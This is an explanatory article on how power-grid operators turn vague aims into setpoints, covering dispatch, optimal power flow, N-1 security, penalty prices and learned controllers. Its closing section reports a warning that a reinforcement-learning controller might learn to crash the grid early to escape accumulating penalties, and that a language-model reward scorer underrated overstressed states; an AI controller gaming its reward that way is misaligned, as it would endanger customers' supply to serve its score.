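# Translating vague high-level intents into actions on critical infrastructure

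## How does a goal become a setpoint on a power grid?

Critical infrastructure is the equipment that a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, dams, water mains, and telephone and data networks. Its operators state their aims in general terms, like "keep costs down without risking supply", but the equipment accepts only exact values, which engineers call setpoints. A setpoint might be a generator's output in megawatts (MW), a transformer's voltage or the opening of a dam's gate. To turn an aim into setpoints, somebody has to decide what it means given the equipment, the hour and the weather. Optimisation programs now do much of this work on power grids, and researchers are also trying out controllers that learn by trial and error and language models that process the request itself.

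Lawmakers have written down the aim of running a power grid. The U.S. Code (2014) defines "economic dispatch" as running power plants to produce energy "at the lowest cost to reliably serve consumers", within the operational limits of plants and lines. Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) holds a licence that requires a safe, reliable and efficient network. Low cost and reliability conflict, as NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* explains, because backup power protects the supply but consumers pay for it. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) divides the job into reliability, stability, affordability and resilience, where resilience means quick restoration after a fault. Turning these aims into a megawatt figure requires data and further choices.

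### Why supply has to match demand

A grid's wires store almost no energy. Batteries and pumped-storage dams can absorb a surplus, but they count as demand while they do, and supply must still equal demand. PJM, the system operator for all or part of thirteen US states and the District of Columbia, describes its work as a constant balancing act because plants have to make electricity at the instant customers use it.

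Frequency, the number of full cycles the alternating current completes each second, shows whether electricity supply and demand are in balance. Its nominal value is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Great Britain. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, compares an interconnected grid to one large machine in which every generator turns in step. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and frequency falls. Too much supply speeds them up and raises frequency. An uncorrected large shortfall can cause cascading outages or a complete collapse of the grid.

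Operators in a control room watch frequency, line flows and voltages, and tell power plants what to do. The organisation they work for, such as PJM or NESO, is called the system operator. NESO owns none of the lines it runs, and plant owners at PJM keep physical control of their machines, so operators mostly send instructions. *Future of GB's Electricity National Control Centre*, written before 2025 by Leslie, then head of the British control room, gives a figure of around 200 instructions an hour for the 300 to 400 generators in the balancing market.

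### From the day before to a fraction of a second

Operators reach those instructions in layers, and each layer leaves less time for second thoughts than the one before.

The first layer is scheduling. US system operators choose a day ahead which plants will run, because large plants take a long time to start and their owners have to arrange fuel, according to *RTO in America*, a guide from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Owners offer electricity at a price for each hour of the next day, and the operator takes the cheapest mix that meets forecast demand, according to FERC. This optimisation problem is called unit commitment. Frank and Rebennack's *An introduction to optimal power flow* (2016) formulates it as minimising cost, with an on-or-off variable for every plant in every period. The cost includes starting plants up and shutting them down, and the limits include how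 fast a plant can change its output and how much reserve must be kept ready.

Reserve is capacity that a system operator leaves unused so that it can replace a sudden loss of supply. The Energy Systems Integration Group's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025) ties the amount of reserve to the largest loss that an area expects, and NESO uses much the same measure.

People have the most room for judgment at this stage. PJM's engineers and dispatchers check the market's result against their own forecast and the reliability rules, and may schedule more plants. In Great Britain, one team plans the network from 24 hours to four hours ahead, and another takes over for the last four hours, according to NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?*.

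The next step is dispatch, which means deciding how much each generator, battery or flexible load should produce or consume and instructing it to do so. PJM's dispatch program runs every five minutes, or whenever an operator starts it. According to *EMS*, a PJM presentation (Shah, 2024), the computer needs about a minute and a half to solve a case and 20 to 30 seconds to display it. The operator then takes two to two and a half minutes to review it and three seconds to approve it. The new values are on their way to the plants about ten seconds later.

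Besides approving or refusing, an operator who thinks the forecast is too low can enter a "load bias", a figure in megawatts that the program spreads across the whole region as extra demand. PJM's manual on balancing operations (2024) allows this for errors in the forecasts of demand, wind, solar and imports, for generators that deviate from their stated parameters, for lost data and for emergencies. To set the bias, the operator has to translate a worry about the next half hour into a number, such as 300.

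Demand changes within five minutes, so another program, automatic generation control, makes corrections between dispatch runs. PJM's runs every two seconds. It calculates the area control error, the number of megawatts by which the region is out of balance, from the power crossing the region's borders and the grid's frequency. In an example from NERC, a region has bought 300 MW from its neighbours but is taking 310, so it is 10 MW short. The frequency is 60.01 Hz, slightly high, and the region's share of correcting that is to generate 5 MW less (its obligation is 50 MW for every 0.1 Hz). The net correction is 5 MW more generation, so the program signals plants to increase their output.

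A new signal comes every two seconds, too often for anyone to approve each one, so PJM's operators supervise the program instead. They choose whether it follows frequency, border flows or both. They can also add a correction term by hand and switch to another frequency source if the first one fails.

Governors respond faster still, within milliseconds to seconds, and without any signal from the control room. A governor is a speed controller at the plant, which NERC likens to a car's cruise control. It measures the local frequency and changes the plant's output to counteract any error. A setting called the droop determines how strongly it responds. At the typical droop of 5%, a frequency error of 3 Hz would change the plant's output by its full capacity, so a fall of 0.3 Hz raises output by about a tenth of capacity.

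Protective relays act too quickly for a person to intervene. A relay opens a circuit when a measurement crosses a threshold. Some relays disconnect a short-circuited line. Others disconnect blocks of customers when frequency drops too far, to keep the rest of the grid running. This is called automatic load shedding, and it happens within fractions of a second to a few seconds after frequency reaches the threshold. People still make the decision, but long in advance, when they choose the relay settings. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires every transmission system operator to specify the settings of its protection equipment and to review its protection strategy at least once every five years.

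The loss of a large generator, which NERC describes as a daily event on an interconnected grid, involves most of these layers. At first, the spinning masses of the other generators supply the missing energy and slow down, which lowers the grid's frequency. In a recorded case from the western United States, frequency reached its lowest point after about ten seconds. Governors stop the decline, but automatic generation control and the reserves are needed to bring frequency back to 60 Hz. For large disturbances, PJM has fifteen minutes to return its control error to zero or to its value before the disturbance. Shah estimates that the dispatch program may need 10 to 15 minutes before its results reflect the loss. During that time, the grid runs largely on reserves and settings that people chose beforehand, plus whatever the operator on shift can add by calling on the reserves.

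### Optimal power flow

The central calculation in dispatch is optimal power flow (OPF), which finds the cheapest setpoints that obey the physics and limits of the network. FERC's *Optimal Power Flow and Formulation Papers* trace it to Carpentier's 1962 formulation. System operators solve an approximate form of it yearly for planning, daily for scheduling and as often as every five minutes for dispatch.

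The model treats the grid as a set of nodes joined by lines. A node may have a generator, customers, both or neither. The decision variables, the quantities the program can set, are the real power Pᵢ and reactive power Qᵢ of the generator at each node i. Real power does the useful work. Reactive power moves back and forth between the source and the equipment's electric and magnetic fields without delivering net energy, but the grid needs it to maintain its voltages. These choices determine the voltage Vᵢ at each node and its phase angle θᵢ, which measures how far the voltage wave at one node is ahead of the wave at another.

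The program then has to

minimise Σᵢ Cᵢ(Pᵢ)

The optimiser chooses each generator's output so that the total cost of all the generators is as low as possible. This total is the objective function, the number that an optimiser minimises or maximises. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the common quadratic form for each generator's cost, Cᵢ(Pᵢ) = aᵢPᵢ² + bᵢPᵢ + cᵢ, where Pᵢ is the generator's output, cᵢ is a fixed cost, bᵢ is a cost per megawatt, and the aᵢPᵢ² term makes each additional megawatt cost more than the last.

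Everything else is a constraint, a limit that the solution must respect. The power balance comes first. With Dᵢ for the real power and Rᵢ for the reactive power that customers draw at node i, and θᵢⱼ for the difference in angle between nodes i and j, it reads

Pᵢ − Dᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Qᵢ − Rᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

These equations mean that at every node, the power generated minus the power customers use equals the power that flows into the network. G and B describe how readily the connections conduct. The equations are physical laws that no operator can waive. With ordinary lines, a system operator therefore cannot choose the route power takes. It sets the generators' outputs, and the flows result from the equations.

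The remaining constraints are limits that engineers have set:

|Sᵢⱼ| ≤ Sᵢⱼᵐᵃˣ

Pᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ Pᵢ ≤ Pᵢᵐᵃˣ and Qᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ Qᵢ ≤ Qᵢᵐᵃˣ

Vᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ Vᵢ ≤ Vᵢᵐᵃˣ

The first constraint keeps the total power on each line, real and reactive together, below the level at which the line would overheat. The second keeps each generator between its minimum and maximum output. The third keeps the voltage at each node within a band, such as 0.95 to 1.05 times its nominal value.

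This full version is hard to solve because the sines and cosines make it non-convex, so a program can settle on a solution that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall. Fifty years after Carpentier, FERC still knew of no fast and robust method, and thought a good one might save tens of billions of dollars a year. Frank and Rebennack found in 2016 that almost all practical applications instead used a linear simplification, the "DC" approximation, which leaves out reactive power and voltage limits. Engineers then usually check the result with the full equations. A dispatch program may give its answer to the megawatt, but the simplification can be quite inaccurate on heavily loaded lines, which are the ones operators worry about.

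### A city, two plants and two lines

Take a city that needs 100 MW. Plant A, far away, produces at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Plant B, beside the city, produces at $50. Either could supply the whole city. Two identical parallel lines link A to the city, and each has a rating of 60 MW. With losses and voltages left out, and A and B standing for the plants' outputs, the problem is short:

minimise 20A + 50B

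subject to A + B = 100, A/2 ≤ 60, A ≥ 0 and B ≥ 0

The term A/2 comes from the physics. In the linear model, which Ferris (2026), in *Markets and Pricing*, also uses, the flow on a line is its susceptance (the B of the balance equations, a property of the line) times the difference in angle between its two ends:

Fᵢⱼ = Bᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ)

Both lines connect the same two nodes, so they have the same angle difference, and identical lines carry equal power. If one line had twice the susceptance of the other, it would carry two thirds of the power. With a total flow of 100 MW, it would carry 67 MW, above its 60 MW limit, while the other line would use only about half its capacity.

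With equal lines, the cheapest dispatch is A = 100 and B = 0. It costs $2,000 an hour and puts 50 MW on each line. Every constraint holds, with 10 MW to spare on both lines.

Now one line fails. Plant A is still producing 100 MW and the city is still using 100 MW, so the remaining line has to carry all of it, 67% above its rating. If a relay then disconnects that line as well, the city loses its entire supply, because plant B is idle.

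N-1 security is the rule that excludes this. The grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. The European Commission words it as a demand on what is left: the remaining elements have to cope with the new situation without violating the security limits. European system operators have to test for this at least every 15 minutes by simulating each failure on a list, the contingency list. Frank and Rebennack show how the rule enters the optimisation. Let u stand for the setpoints, x₀ for the flows and voltages in normal operation, and xₖ for the flows and voltages after failure k. Then:

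minimise f(u, x₀)

subject to g₀(u, x₀) = 0 and h₀(u, x₀) ≤ 0

and, for every failure k on the list, gₖ(u, xₖ) = 0 and hₖ(u, xₖ) ≤ 0

Here f represents the cost, g the power balance and h the limits. The problem is to find the cheapest setpoints that work today and would still work, unchanged, after any one of the listed failures.

For the two plants, this adds one constraint, A ≤ 60, since a single line must be able to carry all of A's output. The solution becomes A = 60 and B = 40. Plant A now costs $1,200 an hour and plant B $2,000, for a total of $3,200. Losing plant A is also easier to handle, because B would have to increase its output by 60 MW instead of going from zero to 100 MW.

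Security adds $1,200 an hour, or 60%, to the cost of the cheapest dispatch, and the city pays this in every hour when no line fails. Security also raises the market price. US markets price electricity at each location by the cost of supplying one more unit there, including losses and congestion. That unit comes from plant A at $20 under the cheapest dispatch, but it has to come from plant B at $50 under the secure one.

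The objective in Frank and Rebennack's formulation includes only the cost of normal operation, so the program does not weigh the cost of protection against its benefit. A failure is either on the list or off it, regardless of how often it occurs. A line that fails once in thirty years gets the same treatment as one that fails every winter if both are on the list.

N-1 also leaves more room than the formula suggests. European rules let a line exceed its normal rating for a short time after a failure, provided that the system operator has prepared a remedy that works within that time. If the surviving line can carry 100 MW for fifteen minutes and plant B can start and reach 40 MW within ten, A = 100 satisfies the rule and the cost returns to $2,000 an hour. But if both lines hang on the same towers and a storm is coming, the limit may be stricter. The system operator has to add a double failure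 to the list when weather makes one significantly more likely. If plant B cannot then step in quickly enough, the only safe dispatch is A = 0 and B = 100, at $5,000 an hour. The regulation also waives N-1 where a failure would have only local consequences, unless the member state decides otherwise. The plants' costs, the lines' normal rating and the aim of keeping costs down without risking supply are the same in all of these cases.

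### Three routes from the goal to the number

In the example, people translated the goal before the optimiser ran. They decided that "keep costs down" means minimising 20A + 50B and that "without risking supply" means A ≤ 60, so the optimiser only had to do the arithmetic. PJM's five-minute dispatch works the same way on a far larger scale. Engineers write the objective function, the limits, the list of failures, and the penalty prices that apply when no dispatch can respect every limit.

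Designers can instead train a controller to go straight from readings to setpoints. They give it a score to maximise, the reward function, and let it practise, usually on a simulated grid. Given a demand of 100 MW and two lines in service, it should set plant A to 60 MW and plant B to 40 MW without anyone having to write the constraint A ≤ 60. But the danger of losing a line has to be part of its training, either in the score or in the failures it practises on, or it won't learn to keep plant B running.

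The third route starts from the operator's own words. Shen and colleagues test language models on requests to change a standard OPF problem. The model writes the change as code, and an ordinary solver then computes the setpoints. Some requests include the number, such as "Increase active loads at Bus 7 by 10%" (a bus is a node of the grid). Others describe a situation, such as "heatwave conditions with elevated risk of transmission line thermal sag". Hot lines sag towards the ground, so their limits should come down, but the request doesn't specify by how much. In the two-plant city, the heatwave request is consistent with lowering each line's rating from 60 MW to either 55 or 50 MW. A 55 MW rating moves the secure dispatch to 55 and 45 MW, at $3,350 an hour, while a 50 MW rating moves it to 50 and 50 MW, at $3,500.

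## What does a vague goal leave undecided?

In the two-plant city, A = 100, A = 60 and A = 0 can each pass for keeping costs down without risking supply. To pick one, somebody has to settle six things that the goal leaves open:

- how much of one aim to give up for another
- what measurable quantity stands for each aim
- over what period to count it
- whose interests count
- which limits are absolute
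- which aim gives way when no dispatch can satisfy them all

"Cut emissions" leaves the same six questions open. System operators have had to answer them to run a dispatch program, and most of their answers are numbers in market rules.

### What is it worth to avoid a risk?

The constraint A ≤ 60 puts security beyond price. A penalty price makes it something to buy. It is the cost charged in the objective function for each unit by which a constraint is broken. To measure the breach, engineers add a "slack" variable, s:

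minimise 20A + 50B + ps

subject to A + B = 100, A − s ≤ 60, and A, B and s ≥ 0

Here s is the number of megawatts by which the flow on the surviving line would exceed its rating after a failure, and p is the penalty price per MWh of that overload, which is set in a settings file. Moving 1 MW from A to B costs $30 an hour and removes 1 MW of overload. If p is $29, the cheapest answer is A = 100, which would leave the surviving line overloaded by 40 MW if a line failed. If p is $31, the cheapest answer is A = 60, which gives the city N-1 security for an extra $1,200 an hour. The answer jumps from 100 to 60 because every megawatt costs the same to move.

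On a real grid, power spreads over many lines, so moving 1 MW of generation from one plant to another may relieve an overloaded line by only a few hundredths of a megawatt. If it relieves the line by 0.01 MW, removing 1 MW of overload requires moving 100 MW. With the same $30 gap between the plants, the threshold rises to $3,000.

That is within the range of the penalties in Texas. ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025), from the system operator for most of the state, sets a penalty for each megawatt of overload that would follow a failure. The penalty is $4,500 on lines above 200 kilovolts (kV), $3,500 between 100 and 200 kV, and $2,800 below 100 kV. ERCOT's program would therefore prevent this overload on the two higher-voltage classes of line and allow it on the lowest.

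In ERCOT's outline of the method, such figures are the largest price incentive worth giving a plant, divided by the smallest effect on the line worth considering. Its illustrative values of $500 per MWh and 10% give $5,000. Both inputs are judgements, and early on these could be informal. ERCOT's working paper *Maximum Shadow Price* (2008) gives a typical range of $3,000 to $10,000 and adds, "I think we could go even lower." The process is more formal now, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, has to approve both the method and the values. According to ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026), a committee recommended another change to the same rules in July 2026, which also needs the regulator's approval.

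These penalties also feed into the market price, which is one reason not to set them much higher. To bring in a plant that charges $2,000 per MWh and has a 2% effect on the line, ERCOT would need a penalty of $100,000. That could add $50,000 per MWh to the price at places with a strong effect on the same line. Setting the penalty therefore means balancing protection of the line against what customers pay. ERCOT concludes that no set of values can meet its aims for reliability and efficiency and also keep every price below its cap on offers.

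If an overload persists for more than 20 hours in 30 days whatever the program does, ERCOT recalculates the penalty and can lower it to $2,000. It reviews these cases every year, and its *Change to maximum shadow prices for constraints previously determined as irresolvable* (2025) announced the latest changes for 1 January 2026. The lines whose overloads the program is least able to fix can therefore have the least weight in its objective, presumably because a higher penalty would raise bills without fixing the overloads.

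### The value of lost supply

A penalty price could instead be based on the harm a blackout does. Economists measure this harm as the value of lost load, the loss to customers for each MWh they wanted but did not get. The Texas regulator asked for an estimate, and ERCOT hired the consultancy Brattle, which surveyed customers. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) estimates a system-wide average of $35,685 per MWh for a one-hour outage.

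Suppose that in the two-plant city, the failure of either line blacks out the whole city for an hour when A = 100 and does no harm when A = 60. By that figure, the blackout costs 100 × $35,685, or about $3.6 million. Security costs $1,200 an hour, so it pays for itself only if a line fails at least once every 2,974 hours, or about three times a year. If a line fails once a year, the expected damage is roughly $10 per MWh of overload. That is below the $30 threshold, so a program with a $10 penalty price would leave the city exposed. If a line fails once in thirty years, the blackout would have to last nearly four days to justify the cost of security.

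The calculation assumes that power returns after an hour and that the failure stays in one city. Neither assumption holds in a cascading blackout, so the calculation is not a good argument for dropping N-1 security. It still shows how far apart two reasonable readings of "without risking supply" can be. ERCOT's $4,500 is more than 400 times the $10 from this calculation. But ERCOT's figure has a different purpose, since it has to be high enough to change the output of plants that barely affect the line, and ERCOT bases it on plants' prices rather than the odds of a failure.

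An average also hides who bears the loss. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load (VOLL) Study for the ERCOT Region*, a presentation of the results, reports very large values per MWh for small businesses, because they lose a moderate amount in each outage but use little electricity. For example, a shop that used 5 kW and lost $300 in an hour without power would have a value of lost load of $60,000 per MWh. For a factory that used 5 MW and lost $50,000 in that hour, the value would be $10,000 per MWh. If the system operator had to shed 5 MW, it could cut off the factory or a thousand such shops. A program that minimises the total loss would always cut off the factory, while a rule that spreads outages evenly would sometimes cut off the shops. Neither rule follows from "without risking supply", and a program using the system-wide average would count both options as the same loss.

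The length of the outage also matters. A cold store loses little in the first hour and perhaps its whole stock by the next day. A program that used a single value per MWh, based on a one-hour outage, would count cutting off one household for ten hours as equal to cutting off ten households for one hour.

### How much is "cut emissions"?

"Cut emissions" gives a direction and no amount, much as the heatwave request in Shen and colleagues' test did for line limits. Suppose that plant A emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh and plant B 0.4. Moving 1 MWh from A to B avoids half a tonne and costs $30, which makes $60 a tonne. With a carbon price of c dollars a tonne, the objective function becomes

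minimise (20 + 0.9c)A + (50 + 0.4c)B

and B is the cheaper plant only when c is above 60. At $59, the secure dispatch stays at A = 60 and B = 40, and the city's supply emits 70 tonnes an hour, exactly as it would with no carbon price. At $61 it jumps to A = 0 and B = 100. Emissions fall to 40 tonnes, and the cost of generation, without the carbon charge, rises from $3,200 to $5,000 an hour.

A carbon price of $40 a tonne also lowers the cost of security, because it shrinks the cost gap between the two plants from $30 to $10 per MWh. Any penalty price above $10 then results in N-1 security. Someone who set the penalty at $20 and later added this carbon price would get N-1 security without intending to.

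A limit on tonnes gives a different result from a price per tonne. Under a cap of 60 tonnes an hour, the answer is A = 40 and B = 60, at $3,800 an hour. No carbon price in this example would single out that split. Somebody also has to choose the period the cap covers. If the cap is 1,440 tonnes a day, which is the same average, plant A can run at 40 MW all day, or at 60 MW for sixteen hours and stop for eight. Both plans emit 1,440 tonnes and cost $91,200, so the program ranks them equally, but an engineer might prefer the first because it avoids restarting plant A every day.

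A goal of lower emissions also leaves open what to measure. Counting total tonnes of carbon dioxide makes sense for the climate, because the effect is the same wherever the gas is emitted. But if the person who set the goal wanted cleaner air for the city's residents, moving production to plant B, which is beside the city, could make their air worse even as total carbon dioxide falls.

"Cost" is no clearer, since it could mean the cost of running the plants or what customers pay. Security adds $1,200 an hour to the cost of running the two plants, but at the resulting $50 market price, customers' bills rise from $2,000 to $5,000, before any refund of the difference between what they pay and what the plants receive. Running plant B alone would cost customers no more than the secure dispatch does, so a program told to minimise bills need not run plant A at all, unless B is also short of capacity.

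### When the limits cannot all hold

Sometimes no dispatch satisfies every limit, and the penalty prices then also determine which limits the program breaks. SEMO, the market operator in Ireland, describes the usual arrangement, in which slack variables let the program return an answer that breaches some limits slightly, and the coefficients on those variables set the order in which it breaches them.

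The Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the market in the country's east and south, publishes its order in full. Its *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) states each penalty as a multiple of the market price cap, the highest price the market allows. All the factors that protect security are above 1, because otherwise the program would break a limit while an expensive plant still had power to offer.

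| What the program would have to breach | Penalty, in multiples of the price cap |
|---|---|
| Reserves for correcting frequency | 4 to 10 |
| Line ratings after a failure | 30 |
| Voltage and other stability limits after a failure | 35 |
| Supply to customers (load shedding) | 150 |
| Equipment safety limits after a failure | 360 |
| How fast a plant can change its output | 1,155 |

AEMO's program uses up reserves first, then gives up N-1 security, then cuts off customers, and only after that lets a failure push equipment past its safety limits. It ranks line ratings below stability because a line can usually withstand an overload for well over five minutes, the length of a dispatch interval.

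These factors are ranks more than prices. Multiplied by a price cap of 13,100 Australian dollars, which appears in one of AEMO's formulas, they make an overload after a failure cost $393,000 per MWh and load shedding nearly $2 million. The load-shedding factor is 150 because AEMO wanted all five reserve services to give way at four plants at once before any customer loses power. The factors for those services add up to 37, so the load-shedding factor had to exceed four times that, or 148. It was not based on an estimate of what a blackout does to people.

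To see how the order works, suppose a fault limits plant B to 20 MW while the city still needs 100 MW. The system operator can run plant A at 80 MW, which would overload the surviving line by 20 MW if the other failed, or cut off 20 MW of customers now. The first option risks the whole city's supply, while the second is certain to cut a fifth of it. The phrase "without risking supply" does not settle which is better. Under AEMO's factors of 30 and 150, plant A runs at 80 MW.

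In Texas, the answer would have changed in December 2025. Until then, ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2024) priced a shortfall in steps, from $250 per MWh for the first 5 MW to $400 for the part between 10 and 20 MW, and far more beyond that. ERCOT kept the first steps low because reserve plants under automatic control would make up a small gap. It described this pricing as a trade-off between some loss of reliability and the cost to the companies that supply customers. Running A higher would have cost $20 for the energy and $4,500 for overloading a large line, so the program would have left the 20 MW gap.

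ERCOT started a new dispatch system on 5 December 2025 (ERCOT, *RTC+B*, 2025). ERCOT now applies a single penalty to any shortfall, equal to the sum of the value of lost load in force, the real-time offer cap and $4,052.01. With the $2,000 offer cap in ERCOT's examples, the penalty is more than $6,052 whatever the value of lost load, so the program would now run A at 80 MW and accept the risk of an overload, even though the operator's goal would be the same as before. The real program also buys reserves in the same calculation, but the two-plant city has none.

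Whether a limit is absolute can depend on when the program runs. In ERCOT's day-ahead market, the penalty for breaking the limit that covers a failure on one of the largest lines is $1,000,000 per MWh, which is meant to ensure that the program never breaks it. In real time, the penalty for the same kind of breach is $4,500 per MWh. ERCOT explains that the day-ahead program also decides which plants to start, so its penalties have to outweigh the cost of starting them. ERCOT staff can change the day-ahead values only if the responsible director agrees.

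A request to "keep the lights on" also doesn't specify whose supply to protect when power is short. In a shortage, California's system operator (CAISO) trims the schedules of buyers and sellers who accept any price, and penalty prices determine whose are cut first (CAISO, 2021). Those schedules include supply for Californians, exports, and power that only crosses the state on its way elsewhere. CAISO revised the ranking in 2021, when it was responding to an order from FERC.

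### Is it better to leave the goal vague?

Vague goals can be defended. The people who write a licence or a statute cannot foresee every storm, and a loose goal lets the operator on shift use what they know at the time. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, argue that some operating rules cannot be expressed as numbers. An operator may understand such a rule, but how it applies depends on the context and on several limits at once.

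System operators leave room for this kind of judgement. AEMO may change its penalty factors when they produce unreasonable results in real time. In Texas, if the overload remains when the penalty reaches its maximum, people take over. They may switch lines, start more plants, override the limits on a plant's output or prepare to cut off customers.

But the program still runs every five minutes, and it cannot run without a penalty price. Leaving the term out of the objective is the same as setting p to zero, so the risk doesn't count and A = 100. Making the limit absolute amounts to setting p to infinity. Even Tu and colleagues, who want to preserve rules in words, use a language model to turn the rules into a score, then add that score to the reward function with a weight that somebody has to choose.

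It then matters whether anyone knows that a choice was made. In California, two of the values proposed for a new market turned out to be the software vendor's defaults. CAISO later found that it could lower them without changing the order of priorities. By then it had begun a proper review, and it planned to discuss the analysis with market participants and publish the values at least 30 days before the market opened (CAISO, 2008). A bad value can also go unnoticed for years if nothing tests it. SEMO reported that none of its four penalties had taken effect in hundreds of runs since November 2007.

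The numbers are easier to find today. AEMO held a formal consultation, as Australia's electricity rules require, before it gave a new one-second reserve service a factor of 9. In Texas, committees review the values before they reach the regulator. So these choices aren't secret, and vagueness in the law is useful here because it lets regulators revise the figures as the grid changes without rewriting the law.

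Publishing a number doesn't make its meaning obvious, though. According to ERCOT (2014), Texan committees revised the price of a shortfall in 2014 because the cap on offers was about to rise to $7,000 and then $9,000. A reader who finds $2,800 in the current rules would have to do some arithmetic to learn what it means for a small line. If moving power between two plants has a 1% effect on the line, Texas will pay at most 1% of $2,800, or $28 per MWh, to avoid an overload.

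## How do learned controllers turn a reward into setpoints?

An optimiser uses its penalty coefficients every time it runs, but a learned controller uses them only during training, when they influence the weights of its neural network. After training, nobody can read an individual coefficient from the network or change it separately.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by adjusting its weights so that choices with a high reward become more likely. Tu and colleagues used it to train controllers for two standard test grids, one with 30 nodes and one with 118.

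### From readings to setpoints

At every step, the controller receives a description of the grid, called the state. In this case the state sₜ holds the real and reactive power that customers draw at each node, Dₜ and Rₜ, and each generator's output in the previous hour, Pₜ₋₁. The controller responds with an action aₜ, which holds the real power each generator should produce, Pₜ, and the voltage it should maintain, Vₜ:

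sₜ = {Dₜ, Rₜ, Pₜ₋₁}

aₜ = {Pₜ, Vₜ}

A simulator solves the power balance equations for these setpoints to find the resulting line flows and voltages. The reward function scores the result, and the simulation moves to the next hour's demand. Each simulated day has 24 steps, and training lasts 50,000 steps, or a little over 2,000 days.

A neural network called the policy turns a state into an action. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow an action in a given state. Training shifts the policy towards actions for which the critic predicts more reward, with some random noise so that the policy also tries variations. After training, the policy runs without the critic, the simulator or the reward. It takes the latest readings and returns setpoints in a single pass, without solving an optimisation problem. Its main advantage is speed, since the full OPF problem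 is slow to solve.

Controllers for buildings work in much the same way. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a policy that sends its choices through the building's management system to ordinary control loops, which carry them out.

The policy maximises a sum of rewards over time, which *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of grid controllers, writes as

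E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

E is the expected value, r is the reward at each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Tu and colleagues set γ to 0.99 on the smaller grid and 0.95 on the larger. From the first hour of the day, an overload in the last hour therefore counts 79% as much as an immediate one on the smaller grid and 31% as much on the larger. The phrase "without risking supply" doesn't specify how much less a risk should count because it is 23 hours away. Designers usually choose a γ that makes training work well, but that choice also determines how much the later risk counts.

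### A reward with words in it

The physical part of the reward in Tu and colleagues' work is

rₑₙᵥ = −(W C + Σₖ Wₖ λₖ vₖ)

where C is the cost of generation and vₖ measures how far the setpoints break each kind of limit. There are four kinds: line ratings, voltage bands, generators' reactive power, and ramping, which is how fast a plant can change its output. The weights W and Wₖ are fixed. The multipliers λₖ change during training.

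A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, adds a second score, Φ, so that the full reward is

r = β rₑₙᵥ + α Φ

with α and β as two more fixed weights. At regular intervals the model receives the state, the action and the physical outcome, along with instructions to put safety first. It has to decide whether the grid is in a safe state, find the worst violation, judge whether the controller's response fits it and look at the recent trend before it picks a score. Asking it at every step would be slow, so each score stays in force until the next one. The controller therefore earns or loses points at many steps for something it did earlier.

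The model also sometimes underrated how serious badly overstressed conditions were, and a policy that trains on such scores drifts towards accepting those conditions. Tu and colleagues therefore bring in a human expert when violations are severe or repeated, when scores stay low, or when a score doesn't match the physical outcome. The expert can correct the score or rewrite the scoring instructions for later steps. Tu and colleagues don't report how often the expert had to step in, so it is hard to say how much labour the method needs.

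They tested three versions of the controller on ten simulated days each:

| Test grid | Training reward | Generation cost | Share of limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nodes | Physical only | 577 | 7.41% |
| 30 nodes | With language model | 555 | 4.26% |
| 30 nodes | With language model and expert | 613 | 2.53% |
| 118 nodes | Physical only | 212,000 | 9.61% |
| 118 nodes | With language model | 142,000 | 9.33% |
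| 118 nodes | With language model and expert | 178,000 | 8.29% |

On the small grid, the improvement in safety is much larger than the variation between test days, but on the large grid the two are about the same size. There, the expert's version breaks limits at a rate 1.3 percentage points lower than the plain version, and results vary by 1.2 to 1.6 points from day to day. Each version was also trained only once, with one random seed, and the versions might have ranked differently with another seed.

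None of these controllers is close to fit for a control room. On standard versions of the two grids, even the best controllers break about two limits in an average hour on the small grid and more than 30 on the large one. Their costs are also hard to compare, because breaking limits saves money, as happened with A = 100 in the two-plant city. The results don't include a comparison with an ordinary solver on the same ten days, which would help most.

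The physical reward also has no term for N-1 security. It counts only the limits that the setpoints break now, not those they would break after a failure, and the state doesn't record which lines are in service. In the two-plant city, a controller with this reward would learn to run plant A at 100 MW. It would learn to run A at 60 MW only if a written rule led the language model to score the cheaper dispatch lower.

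### How to express "never" and "prefer not"

The simplest way to discourage something is a fixed penalty. *Building HVAC Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning via Neural Network Based Model Approximation* (2019) adds a cost term to a term for broken constraints, with a weight λ between them that needs careful tuning. The weight determines how much a broken constraint counts against cost, though whoever sets it may have another purpose in mind. In *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* (2024), a data centre draws around 100 kW, and each watt is weighted by 0.00001 to bring the energy term to the same scale as the temperature term. That weight also determines how many kilowatts a degree is worth, and the data centre's owner would probably choose a different value.

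Making a penalty enormous so that a controller will never incur it can backfire. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that if most rewards are negative, a controller may learn to crash the grid early, because the crash stops the losses. For example, if each five-minute step on a stressed grid earns −2 and a blackout adds a penalty of 100, surviving a week of 2,016 steps earns −4,032, while crashing at the first step earns −102. To avoid this, the designers kept the reward mostly positive. They describe the early crash as a risk and do not report that a controller did it.

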